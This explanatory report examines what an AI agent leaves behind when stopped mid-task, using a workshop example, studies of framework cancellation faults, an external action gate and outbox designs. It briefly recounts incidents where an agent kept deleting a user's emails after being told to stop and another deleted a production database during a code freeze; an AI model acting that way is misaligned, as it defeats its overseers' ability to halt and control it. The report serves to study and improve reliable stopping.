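# Pending messages and commitments when an AI agent stops before its task is finished

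## What an agent leaves behind when it stops

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works through a task by using tools to search the web, edit files, fill in forms and send messages. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves the word for systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. The model makes a plan, takes an action, reads what came back (a search result, an error, somebody's reply) and revises the plan before acting again. It can repeat this loop for hours. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal, and the people it deals with outside the principal's side are its counterparties.

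An agent's work can end early in several ways. A user may cancel it. The agent may give up because it finds no way forward or because the model objects to the task. The program may crash or reach a limit on time or spending. The principal may also withdraw the agent's authority, for instance by revoking its access to a mail account. What the agent leaves unfinished depends on how it stops. A cancelled agent may get a few seconds to clean up, but a crashed one gets none, and possibly nobody notices until a counterparty complains. An agent whose access has been revoked can't send anything new, but it also can't cancel what it has already queued.

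From here on, this report uses an invented example. An agent is organising a 40-person workshop for a small research group, and it stops on a Wednesday. By then, 28 invitations have reached their recipients and 12 more are still in the mail queue. Three posts announcing the event are in a social media scheduler. The agent has offered a price for lunch to a caterer, who has not answered. It has also promised in an email to one of the speakers that it will confirm her travel by Friday.

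### Who can still change what

The 12 queued invitations and the 3 scheduled posts are pending messages. The agent has written them, but the principal's side can still stop them from going out. Counterparties have no say because they don't know about the messages. In practice, the principal's side is whoever can log in to the mail queue and the scheduler. Those may be two different people, neither of whom was watching the agent.

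The principal has lost that control over the 28 delivered invitations. It can send a correction or call the workshop off, but what happens next depends on up to 28 readers, some of whom may already have turned down other plans or bought a train ticket. Delay also does more harm here than with an unsent invitation, because a reader may buy a non-refundable ticket if the principal waits even a day.

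The catering offer stays open after the agent stops. The principal can usually withdraw it until the caterer accepts. The caterer can accept by email at any moment, without any further action from the principal's side, and may then hold the principal to the price.

The agent also promised the speaker that it would confirm travel by Friday. The principal can still keep that promise if a colleague sorts out the travel, but switching off the agent doesn't cancel the obligation. Normally the speaker would have to release the principal from it. The promise is also the easiest item to miss. The mail queue lists 12 invitations and the scheduler lists 3 posts, but quite possibly no software has an entry for the promise. It is recorded in a sent email and perhaps in the agent's working notes, which may be lost when the program stops.

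These four kinds overlap. If the 28 invitations mention lunch, each of them contains a small promise that depends on the caterer.

Stopping an AI agent ends only the program, so the standard approach to stopping automated cars safely does not carry over. Under SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a car that cannot continue its trip aims for a "minimal risk condition", typically by coming to a stop. A car standing in a fast lane is hardly safe, but it is usually safer than one moving with nobody in control, because most of the danger comes from the motion. After an agent stops, the invitations may keep moving through the queue, the caterer is still deciding, and the speaker is still waiting for a message that nobody now plans to write.

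### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into two layers. Its epistemic state is the notes, beliefs and search results the model is working from, which anyone running the agent can always roll back by deleting the text. Its world state is whatever the agent has changed outside itself, and only some of those changes can be undone. They then sort actions by what it takes to undo them.

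An action $a$ is reversible if it has an exact inverse $a^{-1}$, so that $\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}$: do the one, then the other, and the world is as it was. Creating a file and deleting it is an example. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the user's new wishes. Their examples are a sent email followed by a correction, and a booked ticket cancelled for a fee. An action is irreversible if no such remedy exists or its cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data. They add a class for actions that merely read, which they label idempotent. (Programmers more often use that word for an action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice.)

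A single invitation can belong to any of the three classes. While it sits in the queue, deleting it fully reverses the action, and nobody outside will know. After delivery, the best available remedy is a correction, which leaves the reader with two emails about a workshop instead of none. If the invitation also gave out the speaker's private phone number, a correction can't undo the disclosure to 28 people. The class therefore depends on whether the message has been delivered and what it contains. In their experiments, Zhai and colleagues assign the class to the tool, which is convenient for a benchmark but seems too coarse for a real mail queue.

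The delivered invitation, unlike the queued one, has passed its commit point, the moment after which the sending side can no longer prevent an effect by itself. An email reaches this point roughly when the recipient's mail server accepts the message, and a scheduled post reaches it at publication. An offer to a caterer has two commit points, the first when the caterer receives it and the second, more consequential one when the caterer accepts. The principal can act alone before the commit point, but any remedy after it depends on how someone else responds.

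Undoing a reversible action usually takes little effort. When a compensable action conflicts with the user's new wishes, no algorithm can avoid some loss, and when an irreversible action does, full compliance is impossible. The proof is short because these results are more or less contained in the definitions, but it shows where to look for improvement. A better planner cannot unsend a delivered email, as Zhai and colleagues put it. Tools that come with a way to cancel can help, as can workflows that leave the irreversible steps until late.

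Their attempt to quantify this is less convincing. They define a reversibility ratio $\rho$, the share of a task's tools that are read-only or reversible, and infer that a run of $n$ steps will on average include at least $(1-\rho)n$ steps with unavoidable costs. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If the workshop agent has ten tools and only email is compensable, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the floor is one such step in ten, which is a poor guide for an agent whose main job is sending email.

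The experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of what a late change of mind costs. Zhai and colleagues built three simulated office tasks (planning an event, arranging travel, publishing a report) of 12 to 15 steps each, and ran agents on them with the model DeepSeek-V3. Partway through, the simulated user issued a change that contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. A separate language model then graded the result from 1 to 5. These are the scores for runs in which the user revoked a requirement, with the cancellation handled in four different ways:

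| How the agent dealt with the cancellation | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Knew of it from the start | 4.94 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.46 |
| Rolled back to just before the first conflicting action | 2.94 |
| Ignored it | 2.06 |

Across all kinds of change, the full restart and the selective rollback scored about the same on quality (3.17 and 3.07), but the restart discarded 11.41 finished steps per run and the rollback only 0.78. For someone designing a stop, it matters more whether the agent knew about the change in advance. An agent that did produced nearly perfect work, while one that found out midway lost about a point and a half or more, even with every chance to repair the damage.

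Real cases could well be worse. The tools were simulated, so no recipient had bought a ticket, and the paper's formula for the cost of a change includes the compensating actions and the agent's discarded work but not the recipients' losses. More importantly, the agent in these runs was still available to write its own corrections. After a stop it may not be available, and someone else then has to make the repairs from whatever records exist.

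There is little research on such records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works bearing on agents whose stored state outlasts a single session. It counts open obligations and half-completed purchases as part of that state, alongside memories, and argues that commitments to the outside world must remain traceable to the internal record that authorised them. It finds that the literature concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving state than on recovering or relinquishing it. The paper describes its corpus as a scoped map and not a census, so this is only evidence of an imbalance in the field. In the workshop case, traceability would mean that a colleague could find the promise to the speaker on Wednesday evening without the agent's help.

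### What developers ask of an agent that considers quitting

An agent sometimes decides for itself to stop, and its developer can influence that decision in advance. *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop partway through. Likewise, Claude should ideally raise its concerns before taking on a task instead of abandoning it midway, because incomplete actions can sometimes do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

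Suppose the workshop agent suspects that the research group had no right to use its list of addresses. It should raise this before sending the first invitation. If it waits until after the twenty-eighth, continuing means sending 12 more questionable emails, and quitting leaves 28 people invited to an event that nobody is organising. The guidance doesn't require the agent to finish, though. Anthropic also lists declining to continue among the cautious options it prefers to drastic unilateral action by the model.

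Anthropic wants Claude to comply when the company genuinely asks it to pause or stop, and to voice any disagreement instead of ignoring or undermining the instruction, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful. This is consistent with the surgeon passage if we distinguish an agent's choice to quit from someone else's decision to halt it. But stopping is less reliably harmless for an agent with queued messages, since obeying at once may leave three scheduled posts set to publish. That is a good reason to give the tidying up to someone or something else, rather than let the agent delay the stop to do it, because an agent that may delay a stop to finish its correspondence has an excuse for delaying any stop.

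Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. The preface to the web edition says that Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models, that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, and that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the revision because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions run out. Two general duties in the new version bear on quitting midway. The model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and attend to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's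 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under a new section on human oversight, as summarised in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it should also stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. On a natural reading, an agent that quits with 12 invitations in the queue should at least tell its user about them.

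OpenAI's concern about side effects predates this revision. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes in carrying out a task. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, it described agents that fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new Spec philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An agent stopping halfway through sending a batch of invitations seems to be one such difficult case.

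KIberblick notes that OpenAI also admits its models in production do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Even a model that fully followed either company's guidance could do so only while it was running. If the workshop agent crashes or reaches its spending limit after invitation 28, it cannot raise a concern or warn its user, and what happens to the other 12 invitations depends on the software around it.

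## Whether a stop command also stops the messages

Suppose nothing crashes, but the user presses Stop while the workshop agent is sending its invitations. The screen confirms that the agent has stopped. Any message sent after that confirmation is an orphaned effect, meaning an action that takes place after the operator has been told that the agent stopped. Orphaned effects can occur even when the model behaves correctly, because they come from ordinary features of agent frameworks, the ready-made libraries that developers use to build the agent's loop.

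### Five ways a message can leave after a stop

The cause is often a worker thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the main part. When the model calls the email tool, the framework runs the tool in a worker thread so that a slow mail server won't freeze everything else. If the user then presses Stop, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports a cancelled run, but nothing interrupts the thread, which connects to the mail server a second later and sends the invitation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a similar problem in Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop agent program. Pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect in all three runs.

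A message can also go out while another action waits for approval. Models can request several actions in one turn, and many frameworks run them in parallel. Suppose the agent asks to book a room and to email the speaker, and the developer requires approval for the booking. The framework pauses the booking and asks the user, but it sends the email in the meantime. A user who answers "no, stop everything" is too late to stop the email.

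Retries are a third way a message can go out after a stop. For example, suppose the mail server doesn't respond, the sending code waits 20 seconds before trying again, and the user presses Stop during the wait. If the code checks for a stop only at the start of each step, it will still make the next attempt. Joshi lists a related fault in which the program treats the stop as a failure to recover from. Joshi also suspects that a marker left by an earlier crash can remain after a deliberate stop, so that a restart resumes work the user had ended.

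The workshop agent may also have delegated the invitations to a sub-agent, possibly on another machine. Once its loop ends, the main agent can no longer read the sub-agent's results, but the sub-agent still has its instructions, address list and mail access. The sub-agent may keep sending invitations until someone stops it separately.

Finally, the three posts in the social media scheduler will publish even if the agent stops perfectly, unless someone cancels them in the scheduler itself. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents that gives each scheduled action its own hold switch, which works even after the agent that created the action has finished. An outside scheduler would need an equivalent switch, which the research group can't add.

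### Four conditions, and six frameworks that miss them

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, turned the ordinary meaning of "stop" into four conditions:

- Approval: while a run waits for a decision, no action under its controls takes effect.
- Rejection: a rejected action never takes effect.
- Resumption: each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and starts again.
- Cancellation and timeouts: once the caller has seen the stop, nothing further from the run takes effect.

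All four conditions apply at the commit point, so a tool can keep formatting an email after a stop without breaking any of them, but not hand it over for delivery. Khan inferred the conditions from the controls' names and documentation, and no vendor formally promised them. Khan therefore calls each gap a mismatch and lets the maintainers decide whether it is a bug. That seems fair, though the distinction won't matter to a user who clicked "reject" and whose email was sent anyway.

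For each test, Khan wrote a minimal workflow of plain functions, with no language model, and varied only the control under test. Instead of sending anything, a function added a line to a log, which recorded exactly when and how often the action happened. Khan defined a violation beforehand, so each test had a yes-or-no result, and every result was the same in at least three separate environments. The tests show what the mid-2026 releases permit, but they don't measure how often it happens.

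| Framework | Action running beside an approval pause | Earlier action repeated on resuming | Tool call under way at cancellation | Tool call under way at a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Went ahead | Yes | Finished in a worker thread | Finished |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Went ahead | Yes | Finished | Finished |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Went ahead | No | Finished in a worker thread | Stopped |
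| Microsoft Agent Framework | Went ahead | No | Finished in a worker thread | Finished |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Went ahead | No | Finished in a worker thread | Stopped, or framework refused the timeout |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | No result | Finished in a worker thread | Finished before the error appeared |

All five frameworks that offer approval before an action let the neighbouring action through. A faster human decision would not stop that action, because it finishes before the framework returns control to the program that would pass on the decision. To check that this result was not peculiar to the hand-written tests, Khan also ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause went ahead. None of the 331 actions in later steps on parallel branches did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. A developer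 using LangGraph can therefore avoid this fault by putting the message after the approval on the same branch, rather than in the same step.

Actions are repeated when a framework resumes a paused step by rerunning it from the beginning. LangGraph does this, so a step that sends an email and then asks for approval sends the email again once the user approves. The three frameworks that didn't repeat actions keep a record of completed work.

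Whether a stop command cancels a running tool depends on how the developer wrote the tool. An asynchronous Python tool hands back control whenever it waits for something, and the framework can interrupt it at that point. Such tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but the same logic in a worker thread ran to the end. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous version ran to the end. A user pressing Stop cannot tell which version is running.

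The OpenAI Agents SDK probably has the most sensible timeout behaviour in the table. It doesn't let developers set its built-in timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, so they learn about the problem before any message exists.

Moving to a durable-execution engine may not solve all these problems. Such an engine records each finished step so that it can recover from crashes without repeating work. When Khan tried one, Temporal, it prevented the repetition, but the neighbouring action still went ahead during an approval wait, and tool calls still finished after a timeout. Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly reported back to the engine. Nothing in Temporal's documentation contradicts this behaviour, but the practical problem is the same.

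### How often it happens

To see whether real models trigger the approval fault, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and ran each 300 times. The consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18%. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's chat model for none. The action went ahead whenever a model requested it together with another one, so the differences come entirely from how often each model did this. GPT-4o produced similar totals on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

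The 18% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Khan chose the three tasks because they provoke the pattern, and the test workflow put the pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other, the arrangement that fails. The runs also tested approval pauses, so they don't measure how often a message is sent after a cancellation.

On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from other researchers, the models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Khan found 71 batches of requests that included a consequential action, and none also included a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o combined two consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches. On five tasks that clearly called for two outward actions, such as merging a code change and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Organising a workshop involves many such pairs. Newer models may combine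 more actions or fewer, so developers can't rely on these patterns.

Khan also found 13 reports of these failures in the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern work repeated on resuming, five concern several approvals pending in parallel, and two concern cancellation. In one cancellation report, part of a LangGraph workflow didn't stop. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had ended. None of the five reports about parallel approvals describes an action that went ahead during a pause, so the evidence for that outcome comes only from tests. Thirteen is a lower bound, since operators may never learn of an orphaned effect. For example, the recipient of an orphaned email is the person most likely to notice it, but is unlikely to file a bug report.

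### What the built-in stop controls offer

Zhan and colleagues compared the stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols, using official documentation and released software. Two are protocols that connect separate systems. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to one another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools.

| Framework or protocol | What someone can cancel | Work already under way |
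|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | The receiving agent attempts to cancel it |
| MCP | A request or a task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |
| LangGraph | One run, or several in bulk | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| AutoGen | A run, or the whole runtime | Asynchronous tools and code executors stop; other tools finish |
| CrewAI | Nothing, though time and iteration limits exist | Human review comes after the action |
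| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, at once or after the current turn | Asynchronous tools stop at their next wait; others continue |
| Semantic Kernel | A group of agents (experimental), or the runtime | Agents that have already received messages continue |

The comparison covers later releases of LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK than Khan tested, and the SDK still shows the weakness with tools that can't be interrupted.

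Neither A2A nor MCP guarantees that a cancellation will stop the work. Zhan and colleagues quote the A2A specification's warning that "success is not guaranteed" and MCP's provision that the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". This is reasonable for the receiver, because a server halfway through a payment can't always abandon it. But it means that a cancellation sent to another system is only a request, so the design of a stop should treat the work as still running until the other system confirms that it has ended. A2A also has no command that cancels everything, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one.

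### Why emptying the queue is not enough

Tests by Zhan and colleagues suggest that deleting the messages in the mail queue is not enough. In the tests, one agent produced a faulty output, other agents read it, and an alert fired some time later. At that moment 76 harmful actions were still preventable, and the agents had issued only one of them. Clearing every outgoing queue would have stopped only that one, because the other 75 would come from work that had not yet run.

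The alert in these tests concerned a faulty output, and the other agents kept running after it. A user's stop that ended every process would also have prevented the 75 unissued actions. The same order of operations still applies to a user's stop. The operator should first cut off everything that can create messages, and then deal with the queue. If someone deletes the 12 queued invitations while a sub-agent is still working through the address list, the queue may contain new ones a minute later.

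In the same tests with A2A, cancelling just the faulty agent prevented further harmful actions in only 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had already read its output. Cancelling all agents prevented them in all 42, but it also discarded all of the healthy work at risk. Zhan and colleagues built AIRLOCK to avoid that loss by tracing which agents had read the faulty output and blocking only the affected work. A user who wants the whole workshop stopped would presumably accept the loss.

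Timing probably explains why cancelling everything worked so well here when Khan's cancellations let some actions through. Khan always cancelled while a tool call was under way, whereas in these runs the agents had issued hardly any of the relevant actions when the alert fired.

### A gate outside the agent

Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate, which every outward action must ask for permission. Before sending an email, the tool submits the identity of the run, a key that names the action (for example, the invitation to one particular person) and a flag for whether a human has to approve it. The gate then works through a fixed list of checks:

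1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the tool may send.

Under this arrangement, a worker thread can still keep running after a stop command. But when it tries to send the invitation, the gate blocks it because the run is on the gate's list of cancelled runs. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every type of violation found in the six frameworks, and repeating the 1,200 live runs with the gate produced no early actions.

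In 20 customer-service conversations, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each action, while a typical conversation lasted more than 30 seconds. It allowed all 20 legitimate actions. Connecting a Python tool to the gate takes 22 lines of code. Khan acknowledges that it takes more work to find every tool in a real codebase that acts on the outside world.

That search matters because the guarantee holds only if every outward action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, its messages still go out and nobody gets a warning. Khan offers a stricter set-up in which the operating system blocks all the tools' network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to send, which is annoying but much safer. For the same reason, a tool that can't reach the gate should not send.

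The gate can't take back an action it has released. Suppose the workshop agent scheduled its three posts on Monday. The gate released all three requests to the scheduler that day, so it can't stop the posts after a cancellation on Wednesday, even though none of them is public yet. A complete stop therefore also needs a list of the jobs the agent has placed with outside services and a way to cancel each one.

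Cancelling a run also makes SoundGate drop any messages it was holding for approval. That suits an emergency, but some of those messages may be worth sending. In such cases, an outbox that keeps them for a later decision would be better.

### Telling the agent to stop in words

Many users will type "stop" or "forget about the lunch" rather than look for a button, and expect the agent to understand. Unless the surrounding software recognises and enforces the command, the message works only if the model reads it between actions and then follows it.

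In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents, kept deleting emails from its user's inbox after the user told it to stop. It sent no unwanted messages to outsiders, so the incident shows that a stop command can fail but doesn't show what happens to messages left behind by an agent that has stopped.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 documented incidents with deployed AI systems. In a similar case from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on code changes. They conclude from the incidents that what people can stop or undo depends critically on how much the agent does before a person is next involved. Whoever deploys the agent decides how much that is, and the same model can range from easy to nearly impossible to stop, depending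 on the product.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured how well agents follow a smaller change of mind. They took 165 web tasks, such as finding a product in an online shop, and had a language model add an unnecessary condition to each request. Partway through, at 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run, a simulated user withdrew the condition. The agent succeeded if its result matched the request that remained. These are the numbers of successes, compared with runs in which nobody told the agent about the retraction:

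| Model | Successes when not told (of 165) | Successes when told (of 165) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 27 | 49 |
| Qwen3 | 33 | 47 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21 | 32 |

Every model did better when told about the retraction, but even the best completed only about half of the tasks. Each model also failed 5 to 10 tasks when told that it completed when left alone, though some of these differences may be due to chance. The study has no runs in which the agent received the final request from the start, so its results don't distinguish failures to adapt from failures on tasks that were too hard anyway.

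They also don't directly cover "stop everything", which is easier to understand than a withdrawn detail. The models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the model to interpret a stop command correctly when the program around it can refuse to start another tool.

### Testing a stop

Joshi gives a list of things that should hold after a stop, along with a way to test them. No new tool should start and no new request should go to the model. Open approval questions should disappear, and helper agents should stop too. Crewroom passed its tests for all of these. It nevertheless let a running command finish after Ctrl-C, because a rule against starting tools doesn't cover a tool that has already started. A test for orphaned messages should therefore count what arrives at the other end. The following procedure adapts Joshi's test for that purpose:

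1. Replace the real mail server and scheduler with test versions that record every arrival under a sequence number. The agent's own log is not enough, since Crewroom reported an aborted command that was still running. Zhan and colleagues also scored their runs from records kept at the destination.
2. Stop the agent in each of Joshi's six phases: before a request goes to the model, while the reply is arriving, while an approval question is open, during a slow hook (a script that the program runs automatically at set points), while a tool is running, and during the wait before a retry. For messages, add runs with a busy sub-agent, a full mail queue and a post in the scheduler.
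3. Answer "yes" to any approval question that remains on the screen. One of the faults on Joshi's list is a late approval that still runs the step.
4. Keep watching for longer than the slowest tool, the whole retry schedule and the last scheduled post. Crewroom's command took about 30 seconds to finish, so a five-second test would have missed it.
5. Count every arrival after the software reported the stop. Use sequence numbers to decide what came later, because timestamps can't order two events in the same millisecond.
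6. Repeat each phase, varying the exact moment of the stop. Joshi repeats the open-approval and slow-hook phases 30 times to catch faults that depend on timing.

A single test run is enough to expose some faults. The Crewroom command finished every time, as did every neighbouring action in Khan's random workflows. Rarer faults take repeated runs to find. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

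Suppose the test finds no late messages at all. If a stop leaks with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a streak at least 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Thirty clean runs give a bound of about 10% (9.5% exactly), and 300 clean runs give about 1%. Khan uses a different formula and reports a slightly higher bound of 1.3% for zero leaks in 300 runs.

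Thirty clean runs are fairly weak evidence that a stop command also stops the messages. A command that lets a late message through one time in 20 would pass a 30-run test about 21% of the time, and one that does so one time in 100 would pass about 74% of the time. Even after 300 clean runs, a company that stops agents 1,000 times a month could still see late messages after as many as ten of those stops.

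Pooling runs from different phases bounds only the average rate across phases. Thirty clean runs in each of the six phases make 180, which gives a bound of 1.7% on that average. If late messages occur only while a tool is running, just 30 of the 180 runs could have revealed them, and the bound for that phase is still 10%.

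## Keeping messages unsent until the task is settled

Stopping an agent leaves much less to undo if its messages have not been sent yet. The agent can write its emails, posts and offers to an outbox that records the status of each, and a separate program can send them once the task, or a defined part of it, is settled. If the workshop agent had worked this way, the research group could have deleted all 40 invitations on Wednesday without any invitee knowing about them.

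### Real actions and the outbox

The idea comes from databases. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, defined a transaction as a group of actions that either commits, so that all its effects last, or aborts, so that none do. Aborting means undoing whatever has already happened, so Gray sorted actions by whether they can or must be undone. A protected action, such as changing a database record, can and must be undone by the system. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, doesn't need to be undone. A real action, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane wing, can't be undone once it has happened. Gray listed ordinary message operations as protected, presumably with messages inside the system in mind. Emailing an invitation to a stranger is more like a real action, because it can't be undone once the invitation has arrived.

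Gray's rule was that the system must defer real actions until the transaction commits. Before then, it only writes a log entry describing each action. After the commit, it performs the logged actions. Each action has a number, so if a crash interrupts the work, the system can go through the log again and discard duplicates.

Crash recovery raises a related difficulty called the output commit problem. Many programs recover by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of their state. Suppose the workshop agent saves a checkpoint, chooses 14 May, emails that date to the speaker and then crashes. The restarted agent has no record of the choice, and because it runs on a language model, it may well choose 21 May instead. The speaker would then have the wrong date. To prevent this, the system has to save everything a message depends on before it releases the message, so that recovery never goes back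 to a point before the decision.

The transactional outbox applies the same idea to everyday software. A program often has to update its database and send an email about the update, and it can crash between the two. The email may then never go out if the update came first, or may report an update that was never made if the email came first. With a transactional outbox, the program saves the email to a table in the same database, in the same transaction as the update, so a crash leaves either both or neither. A second program, the relay, reads the table and sends the emails.

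### How Cordon holds messages back

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built an outbox for AI agents. Their system, Cordon, sits between the model and its tools. When the agent calls its email tool, Cordon stores the email instead of sending it. Changes to files go into a private copy of the workspace, which the agent can read but nobody else sees. Each outbox entry has six fields, which might look like this for a workshop invitation:

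| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | The destination | One invitee's address |
| Payload handle | A pointer to the content | The text of the invitation |
| Lineage handle | A pointer to the earlier results behind the content | The address list and the room booking |
| Authority state | Whether the necessary approval exists | Waiting for the head of the group |
| Idempotency key | A label for recognising a repeat of the same action | "Workshop invitation, person 29" |
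| Release status | Pending, released, aborted or manually recovered | Pending |

A task goes through three phases. While it prepares, the agent works and the outbox fills up. Cordon then validates the whole task at once, looking at the file changes, the waiting messages and where their contents came from. Finally it either commits, which makes the file changes permanent and releases the approved messages, or aborts. Chen and colleagues write the condition for a commit as

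$$\mathrm{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(T, C_t) \land \mathrm{staged}(E) \land \mathrm{recoverable}(W, D)$$

Here $T$ is the task, $E$ its external effects, and $W$ and $D$ the files it has written and deleted. $C_t$ stands for what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do and what the system's policy allows, all at time $t$. The time matters when a task is stopped. If the user calls off the workshop on Wednesday, an invitation that was fine on Monday should no longer pass.

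When a task is aborted, Cordon discards the private copy of the files, cancels every pending entry and keeps a record of what it did. A message that lacks only an approval can stay in the outbox until someone decides whether to approve it. After a crash, Cordon aborts automatically if the task had recorded no completed work. If some commands had run, it requests a manual review because it can't verify how far they got. Pending messages remain unsent in the meantime, which is safe, but somebody has to notice them.

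Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent would do something harmful, such as leaking a password in a summary or deleting far too many files. An unprotected agent did the harm in all 45. Existing kinds of defence prevented it in 14, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon intercepted all 45. The comparison somewhat favours Cordon, because the 14 combines results from nine kinds of defence, each tested on only five workflows, and Chen and colleagues wrote their own stand-ins for those defences. On two sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on τ-bench, and 100% in both cases on Terminal-Bench).

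These tests covered harmful workflows. None of them stopped an agent halfway through an ordinary batch of invitations and counted how many had been sent. The closest test rolled back an agent's bad step and checked whether the work could continue. It could in all 15 trials, but that test measured leftover changes to files. Judging from its design, Cordon should handle an abandoned task well as long as nothing has left the outbox.

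### When a staged message counts as sent

When an agent's messages wait in an outbox, the email tool may return "queued" and the model may carry on as if the invitee had the invitation. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) addresses this by treating whatever a model produces as a proposal. The proposal must pass a fixed set of checks before it enters a permanent log, and only the log counts as fact. When an outgoing message passes, the log records only the intention to send it, saved in the same transaction as the change that prompted it. The sending counts as fact only after the system has observed the mail service's response and admitted that response to the log as a separate entry.

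For the workshop, this would distinguish "we intend to invite person 29" from "the mail service accepted the invitation to person 29". A colleague who takes over on Wednesday evening needs that distinction to know whom to contact. The agent also needs it so that it doesn't order lunch for 40 while 12 invitations are still unsent.

Chang and Geng report no invalid entries in nine safety benchmarks, but those benchmarks concern what gets into the log. They say they did not test a message that fails to send after admission, a confirmation that arrives late, or whether an outside service can suppress duplicates. Those are the cases a stop or crash is most likely to produce.

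### Sending twice after a restart

Restarting an agent can make it repeat a message, as can resuming it after an approval pause. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent restored from a checkpoint can repeat even completed payments. They cite the benchmark UndoBench, in which simply retrying an action after its confirmation was lost duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

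Before resending a message, an agent can check whether the first attempt went out. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in a simulated set of services that includes email. Li introduced faults and compared each agent's actions with a record of what had taken effect, in 25,930 runs with nine models. The six strongest models sent a duplicate in 0.5% of runs where the first attempt had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% of runs where the first attempt was still on its way when they checked.

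Li gives a short proof that better models can't fix this second case. Suppose a request to send an email times out at $t_0$. In one world the email never leaves, and in another it leaves at $t_0 + \delta$. An agent guaranteed to finish the job in the first world must resend by some time $t_0 + T$. Let $\lambda$ be the lag before a sent email shows up in a search. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, every check the agent makes before resending gives the same result in both worlds, so it also resends in the second world, and the recipient gets two emails. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When Li let delays vary between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

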